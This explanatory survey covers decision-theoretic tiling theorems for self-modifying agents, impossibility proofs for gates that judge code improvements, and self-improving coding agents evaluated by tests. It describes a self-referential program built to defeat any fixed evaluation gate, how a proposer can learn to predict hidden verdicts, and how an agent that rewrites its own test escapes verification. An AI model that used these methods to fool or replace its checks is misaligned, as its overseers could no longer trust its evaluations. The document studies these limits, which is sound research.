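A UDT 1.0 agent stuck pressing red has a reason to rewrite itself. If it could press green in the first round and rewrite itself to press green in the second, it would expect $10 instead of $5. To prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, a theorem must exclude this kind of problem.

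### Theorems for whole policies

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness, that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy to all the policies that leave its code unchanged. This is because any self-modifying policy can be replaced with its effective policy, which has the same expected utility and contains no self-modification. The agent may still be indifferent between the two.

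Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a world could otherwise punish agents that keep their code. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Policy Fairness also rules out the environment that, after a rewrite, still predicts what the agent's old code would do. It also leaves out a common reason to change a program, which is to make it run faster. The model does not penalise calculation, so faster code has no advantage unless it makes different choices.

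The result explains little about trust. An agent using UDT 1.1 fixes all its responses in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. This conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict.

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open. A second theorem covers it by adding Policy Coordination to Policy Fairness. Policy Coordination requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's responses, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's actual response to the same observation. The agent stuck on red violates this condition because it judges green to be the worse response in each round, even though choosing green twice is the better policy.

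Suppose both assumptions hold and the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying response to every ordinary one at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's response at that observation is at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the supposition, because the effective policy's response is an ordinary action. So UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

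Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this proof too. The agent trusts its later choices because the theorem assumes that it believes its own decisions are good. The proof doesn't use any facts about how the agent makes those decisions.

### The third theorem, step by step

The third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision rule. Consider two observations, such as the robot's morning and afternoon. Let V(x, y) be the expected utility given that the agent responds with x to the first and y to the second, where x is not self-modifying. Two descriptions of the second response matter:

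- J is the response that belongs to the best *joint* choice, the pair (x, y) with the highest V(x, y).
- S is the response that looks best by *itself*, when the agent applies UDT 1.0 to the second observation.

The agent can use these descriptions without knowing which action they pick out. The theorem makes five assumptions.

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not self-modifying.
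- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action has the same expected utility as its harmless double, given that the agent makes the forced response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: with the best choice of x, the agent expects at least as much from "x, and then J" as from the best pair named explicitly. (An argmax is the option for which some quantity is highest.)
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that S and J are the same action.
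- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that its response to each observation is the one UDT 1.0 selects, so it is certain that its second response will be S.

Let m be any self-modifying action, d its double and r the response it forces. The proof is a chain of comparisons, where "max" means the highest value among the options named.

1. E(u | m) = V(d, r). This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
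2. V(d, r) ≤ max over x of V(x, r), because d is one of the options for x.
3. That is ≤ max over x and y of V(x, y), because r is one of the options for y.
4. That is ≤ max over x of E(u | x, and my second response is J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. That is = max over x of E(u | x, and my second response is S), by Action Coordination.
6. That is = max over x of E(u | x), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent was already certain that its second response would be S, so dropping the condition changes nothing.

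Therefore, no self-modifying action is worth more than the best ordinary one. For the robot, rewiring is worth 10 because it guarantees a full charge and the long route. If the assumptions hold, charging fully and leaving the afternoon's choice open is also worth at least 10.

Action Coordination rules out the problem that the agent with the two buttons faced. If the robot assigns probability 0.9 to a full charge, regardless of its route, the long route is worth 9.2 by itself and the short one 4.1. The long route also belongs to the best pair, so S and J agree. If that probability were below 1/3, the short route would look better by itself, and S and J would disagree.

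An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, also assumes that learning one response never changes which other response is best. That assumption fails for the robot, because the short route is better after a partial charge.

### What the agent must know about a choice it has not made

Demski and colleagues single out Faith in Joint Argmax as a weak point. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

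Suppose the robot is only 80% sure that it will take the long route after a full charge. Charging fully and leaving its code alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, while rewiring is worth 10. The robot strictly prefers to rewire itself, even if its existing code would have chosen the long route. Its doubt about its own choice puts the value of leaving the code alone 1.2 below what the argument requires, and steps 5 and 6 preserve that shortfall. If the shortfall were 0.01, no rewrite could look better by more than 0.01.

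The assumption is more demanding for coherent probabilities than the chess comparison suggests. The robot is certain that its afternoon response will be J, so being told this gives it no information. Its expectation after a full charge is a weighted average of 10 and 4, which reaches 10 only if the robot is certain to take the long route. In general, if one later response is strictly best, a coherent agent satisfies the assumptions only if it is certain, given its best first response, that it will make that later one. If several later responses tie for best, it can be uncertain which of them it will make.

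Demski and colleagues consider the theorem Vingean because no single assumption tells the agent which actions it will take. But together the assumptions imply that a coherent agent does know this, and they bring back the zero probabilities of the five-and-ten problem. If a robot is certain it will take the long route after a full charge, it has no ordinary conditional expectation for "full charge, then short route", which step 3 needs to compare the options for y.

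Another weakness is that the assumptions place expectations inside expectations, since the agent must reason about the result of its own calculation. This requires a consistent theory of self-referential probability. Demski and colleagues point to the 2013 system of Christiano and colleagues, but note that it can't feasibly be computed. That system may also give the agent too much self-knowledge. An agent that knows its own expectations to any number of decimal places knows which action has the highest one, unless there is an exact tie. If it also knows that it always takes that action, it assigns the other actions probability zero.

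Reflective oracles would also let an agent predict itself consistently, but *Seeking Collaborators* rejects them as a basis for Vingean trust. An agent that can foresee the output of any computation, including its own, does not need to trust a successor it cannot predict.

The limits on self-modification are also severe, since a real edit to source code could change many responses at once. Demski and colleagues expect that a better proof could relax these limits considerably. They doubt that all limits will disappear for an agent that learns, because such an agent could never observe the full consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

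### Agents that are still calculating

The robot's incomplete confidence is a kind of uncertainty about a calculation, which suggests replacing its fixed prior with a logical inductor. This is difficult under updateless decision theory (UDT), because a UDT agent does what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor's probabilities can be almost anything. In a useful version of UDT, the agent would have to act on its later, better probabilities whenever that did no harm.

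Demski and colleagues show what this would mean with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. If, on tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice tosses, UDT 1.1 uses those tosses to estimate the probability h of heads. Paying is better if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, so the agent pays when h is below 10/11.

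Suppose Omega instead considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and gives it the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that it would have paid. The agent then ignores the practice tosses and always pays. UDT 1.1 therefore uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. More generally, it behaves like an ordinary updating agent when its response to one observation has little effect on the probabilities of other observations or on what it expects after them.

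Extending this to thinking requires deciding what counts as an observation when an agent learns something only by calculating. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's complete list of probabilities as the observation. But a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any the inductor has yet given a considered probability.

In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to price these long sentences so that each day's changes look like ordinary conditioning. Today's price for φ must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices for φ, weighted by how likely each price list is. The next day, the agent conditions on the list that appears.

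This requirement alone is too weak, because an inductor could satisfy it by being certain that its prices will never change, which gives any change probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further constraints, such as requiring the expected value of A + B to equal the expected value of A plus that of B, would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one.

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes a different simplification. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were certain. In the later paper, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine. For example, a robot that wades through a puddle to save time may damage its circuits, even though people wouldn't normally classify wading as a way to edit code. Demski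 regards the change as an incremental improvement. According to MATS, he has since made the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority.

### Stable but stuck with a bad prior

An agent may have no reason to rewrite itself and still choose badly. Suppose its prior gives a probability of one in a million to a strange world whose rulers pay $1 billion to any agent that would throw away $100 in an ordinary world. The policy of throwing the money away brings in an expected $1,000 from the strange world and costs at most $100. An agent that updates keeps its $100 once it sees that it lives in an ordinary world. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) still weighs the strange world by its original probability, so it throws the money away. This is the best policy by its own prior, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself.

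A better prior would fix this case, but an agent has to choose its prior before it has the evidence showing which is better. If it stays fully updateless, it cannot use later evidence to correct a bad prior. If it updates, it loses the $45 policy in counterfactual mugging and regains a reason to rewrite itself. Demski has suggested compromises for repeated problems, in which the agent accepts some of Omega's offers but does not keep paying forever.

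*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that makes an edit exactly when it can prove, from the finite evidence it has, that the edit raises its utility immediately. Such an agent can rationally prefer an edit that weakens its ability to learn. For example, it might allow itself to fit ever more complicated patterns, until a perfect fit to past data no longer indicates how well it will predict new data. UDT's tiling theorems do not cover this agent, because it judges edits by their immediate gain.

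### Would an updateless agent build another like itself?

Fine-Grained Fairness treats forcing a later response as equivalent to making it freely. But UDT, as Demski and colleagues state it, evaluates actions partly by what they are evidence for, and a forced response may be evidence for different things from a free one.

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* examines this problem for ordinary evidential decision theory (EDT). An EDT agent cooperates with others when its choices are correlated with theirs. If it can rewrite itself, however, it would build a different sort of successor, called "son-of-EDT". This successor tries to benefit the agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's at the time of the rewrite, and it looks for further evidence about who they were. It does not cooperate on the basis of correlations it acquires later.

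The same argument is also a problem for an updateless evidential agent. Suppose it will play a prisoner's dilemma tomorrow, with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 to a lone defector. Its opponent will run the same calculation as the agent's code. Neither calculation is connected to today's decision about whether to rewrite that code.

If the agent leaves its code alone, tomorrow it will treat its own choice as evidence about the opponent's choice, and so cooperate. The opponent will cooperate too, so the agent expects a utility of 2. If the agent rewrites itself today to defect, the opponent will still run the original calculation and cooperate, so the agent expects a utility of 3 and has a reason to rewrite itself.

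The example violates Fine-Grained Fairness. Rewiring to defect is worth 3, but the harmless double followed by a free defection tomorrow is worth only 1, because a free defection is evidence that the opponent also defects. The example depends on the opponent having no similar choice today. If the opponent could also rewire itself today, and reasoned just as the agent does, their decisions today would be correlated and both would do better to leave their code alone.

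Demski responds that every tiling result depends on assumptions, so the question for any counterexample is which assumption would exclude it. Here the agent would have to assume that an earlier rewrite has the same correlations as the later choice it replaces. He finds this a large assumption but a natural one for UDT, since it extends the idea that outcomes should depend on an agent's policy and not on the process that produced it.

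The assumption is hard to believe in some realistic cases. The critic who turned the argument against UDT gives the example of a person deciding today how to program an AI system, whose decision is probably correlated mostly with those of other people and similar evolved beings. If the system becomes far more intelligent and makes the choice itself a thousand years later, its decision is probably correlated mostly with those of other advanced systems. The critic would not generally rely on the assumption in practice. Demski's standard is looser than strict tiling. He would count it as a success if UDT did not tile without the assumption but still chose a sensible successor.

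## Can a fixed test tell which changes to an agent's code are improvements?

The tiling theorems take the expected utility of a rewrite as given. In practice, a program that proposes many changes to itself usually estimates it with an automatic check, such as a set of test problems or a second model that reviews the new code. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and co-authors, shows that no such check can always be right, even for a very simple notion of improvement, because a proposed program can run the check on itself and then behave in a way that makes the verdict wrong.

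A *gate* V takes the text of the current program p and of a proposed replacement q, and always halts with "accept" or "reject". A score J measures how good a program is, and q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). J may not be computable. The gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

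### A program that is good only if rejected

Let J be 1 for a program that halts and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and 0 for every other program. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text, we can write a candidate q:

```
q = my own source code
if V(p, q) accepts: output 0
else: output 1
```

The candidate q always halts because V does. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete. Therefore, no gate is both sound and complete.

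This is the same construction as the button program, with a gate in place of the predictor. It works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and ranks some program above another, such as average reward or long-run success rate. The candidate behaves like the worse of those two programs if the gate accepts it and like the better one otherwise.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no program can decide whether what other programs compute has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For a fixed p, "better than p" is such a property, so the result about gates is close to a special case, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges. The paper's direct proof also gives an explicit example of a program that defeats the gate, and anyone with the gate's code could write that program.

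### Choosing from a list

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no searcher that always halts can return an improvement from every list of proposals that contains one and "none" for every other list. The searcher receives p and the code of a program that lists the proposals. It has to find only one improvement, whereas a gate must judge every possible program, which may be too hard a job.

The proof uses a list with a candidate q in first place and p in every other place. When run, q applies the searcher to this list, outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list and the searcher has missed it. The recursion theorem allows q to refer to a list that contains q.

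This result follows from Rice's theorem, though Moser and co-authors present it as a step beyond the theorem, which is about judging programs and not about finding them. For any candidate, we can make a list with that candidate first and p everywhere else. A searcher that worked on every list would return the candidate exactly when it improved on p, so the searcher would also be a sound and complete gate, which Rice's theorem rules out. The paper's longer proof again adds an explicit example of failure.

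### Gates that toss coins

Suppose a gate may toss coins and make occasional mistakes, but must halt however the coins land. It still cannot accept every improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. For any given p and q, such a gate could make only a limited number of tosses, so an ordinary program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability that it accepts. If the program accepted whenever that probability was at least 1/2, it would be a deterministic gate that is always right, which is impossible.

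A program can query a reflective oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. The oracle handles this by answering yes with probability 1/2, which its rules allow. The gate can't do the same, because it must give the right verdict with probability greater than 1/2, whether or not the candidate is an improvement. The oracle is also uncomputable, so a program that queries it gets a random answer and can't calculate the probability behind it. But the gate is itself a program, so a candidate can calculate which verdict the gate is more likely to give and make that verdict wrong.

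Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. Hiding the evaluation is still a common-sense precaution. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program.

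### What a gate that demands proof must miss

The original Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is better, so it accepts only improvements if its axioms are sound. But a test of this kind misses infinitely many improvements, even with the simple score used above.

Let q be a program that outputs 1. It is better than every program that doesn't, including those that run forever. A computer could go through all possible proofs and list every program that the gate would let q replace. If the gate missed only finitely many of the programs that never output 1, we could add them by hand to complete the list. We could then find out whether any given program outputs 1 by running it while waiting for it to appear on the list. No general method can do this, so the gate must miss infinitely many.

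Proving that the new program q is good only requires running it, but proving that the old program is bad is difficult. Fallenstein and Soares noted a similar difficulty for a Gödel machine, which has to put an upper bound on how well it would do if it left its code unchanged.

### A time limit, and what it hides

The guarantees hold again if we change the score. Let the bounded score of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Given a fixed number of proposals and a time limit for generating each, a searcher can run them all and return the first whose bounded score is higher than the current program's. The searcher always halts, returns only improvements in the bounded score, and finds one if the proposals include one.

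The self-defeating candidate is harmless here. The searcher may spend T steps on each proposal, so a candidate that ran the searcher inside itself would need more than T steps and would score 0. Moser and co-authors formalised this result and the two impossibility theorems in the proof-checking language Lean.

However, an improvement in the bounded score can be a loss in the true one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a sequence of updates in which this happens every time. With six tasks, it looks like this:

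| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved too late | Never solved | Solved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update lets the agent solve one slow task quickly but makes it stop solving another. The gate counts only the tasks solved within the time limit, so it accepts all three updates, even though the agent then solves half as many tasks as before. None of these programs refers to itself or tries to fool the gate. Moser and co-authors recommend occasionally running a test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

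### Coding agents that test their own rewrites

Since 2025 several groups have built agents that edit their own code and judge the changes with tests instead of proofs. Each is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the prompts, tools and control code around it. The agent rewrites everything except the model. Most of these groups measure progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

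Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, keep an archive of every version of the agent and let the one with the highest utility make the next edit. Half of the utility comes from the benchmark score, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. Raising the score by ten percentage points counts as much as saving $2 or 60 seconds per problem. The agent has 300 seconds for each problem, and its utility is halved if it runs out of time. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

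Scores rose unevenly, and three successive versions near the end scored 44%, 27% and 53%. With only 50 tasks, a score has a typical sampling error of about seven points, so the highest score may be partly due to luck. The Gödel machine's proof ruled out such luck and also compared a rewrite with everything the machine might do if it waited, whereas this utility measures only how well a version performs now.

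The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and keeps versions that score worse than their parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, add a new version to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The next parent is then drawn at random, with a weight that *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives as

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is the version's score, c is its number of children, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A version that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that scores 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be the next parent.

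After 80 rounds, the best version scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%, and 30.7% on Polyglot, up from 14.2%. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents. A Gödel machine would have needed to prove that such changes were worthwhile before making them. The system did worse when each edit had to start from the latest working version. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so its gains did not come only from fitting the test it evolved on.

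Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. They pool the test results of a version and all its descendants. Suppose version A passed 4 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 30 of 50, while B passed 6 of 10 and its descendants 12 of 30. B has the better score, but A and its descendants passed 57% of their tests, compared with 45% for B and its descendants. The system chooses which version to edit by Thompson sampling on these pooled success rates, so it usually edits A.

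Wang and colleagues ran all three methods from the same starting agent, allowing each 800 test runs:

| Method | Which version makes the next edit | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Highest utility so far | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | High score, few children | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Successful family | 56.7% | 30.5% |

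Every method in the table beat the starting agent on SWE-bench, but each beat the method above it by only two tasks. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's run also broke down partway through. A larger run, on all 500 tasks, is more convincing. In that run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, it raised the score from 34.8% to 40.1%.

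Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how good each version's best descendant will be is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that every edit uses the same amount. The original machine had a single lifetime, earned rewards throughout it, and used up some of it searching for proofs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives up that setting. It also gives up proof, since it can only estimate a family's future performance from its past performance.

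### How many tests would a guarantee take?

Testing can give a guarantee, though a weaker one than proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit to δ the probability that the system will *ever* accept a change that is not an improvement. They run the old and new versions on the same freshly drawn tasks, and accept the new one only if its advantage would be very unlikely without a real improvement. On attempt k, the chance of a mistaken acceptance may be at most δ/(k(k + 1)). These limits never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are.

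This requires many tests. Suppose δ is 5% and a change really raises the success rate by five percentage points. By one of the paper's formulas, about 9,500 paired tests are enough for a 90% chance of accepting the change on the first attempt, and about 20,000 on the hundredth. Other statistical methods may need fewer, but 60 tasks are far too few. In a simulation where the system compared only eight pairs before deciding on each change, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of 40-round runs.

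*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that if the evidence about each change does not grow, limiting the total risk of accepting unsafe changes can also limit how many safe ones are accepted. The gate sorts changes into safe and unsafe by features that overlap between the two groups. Suppose the chance of accepting an unsafe change on attempt n falls as 1/n², or as any other power of n that keeps the total risk finite. The chance of accepting a safe change then also falls so fast that the expected number accepted is finite. If the risk falls more slowly but its total is still finite, the expected number of safe changes accepted may grow without limit, though only very slowly. In Scrivens's example, a gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes accepts at most 87 in a million safe ones. The limit does not apply to a gate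 that proves safety, and a gate can also avoid it by running more tests on each later proposal, as Wu and colleagues do.

Small losses on tasks an agent already handles well are also hard to rule out. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a change's gains on failed tasks to outweigh the largest loss allowed on the others. Suppose every task is simply passed or failed, the rule allows an average change of 5% on previously successful tasks, and measurement error takes up another three percentage points. Once the agent fails fewer than about 7.6% of tasks, the rule rejects every further change, even a good one. A rule based on each candidate's measured losses can allow improvements below that failure rate, but smaller gains may still need more testing.

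### Improvement without a test of improvement

Later systems have made much larger gains. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a system that keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule but gives the agent better evidence for its edits. The agent can compare its attempts at two tasks, or compare its own attempt at a task with an attempt from another family. With the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

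In November, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) introduced ELITE in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. ELITE does not test performance at all during self-improvement. It proposes several improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. It then reads the resulting code, works out which changes are compatible, and writes one new version that combines them. Automatic checks establish only that the program runs and its basic functions work.

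On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repair, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. Evidently, a model that usually proposes sensible edits can make progress without a test of whether each edit is an improvement. But ELITE cannot detect when a working program has become worse, and its performance collapsed without the basic checks.

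Some of the gains in this field may also be easier to get without rewriting the agent's code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites research in which automatic rewriting did no better than using more computation on each task, and sometimes severely overfitted the benchmark.

These systems also prevent the agent from changing part of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its archive or the rule for choosing parents, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if no change can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much risk remains. The original Gödel machine, by contrast, could rewrite even its proof searcher. If a test-based agent could replace its own test, passing the old test would not show that the new one was valid, so the agent would need a separate reason to trust its successor's judgments.
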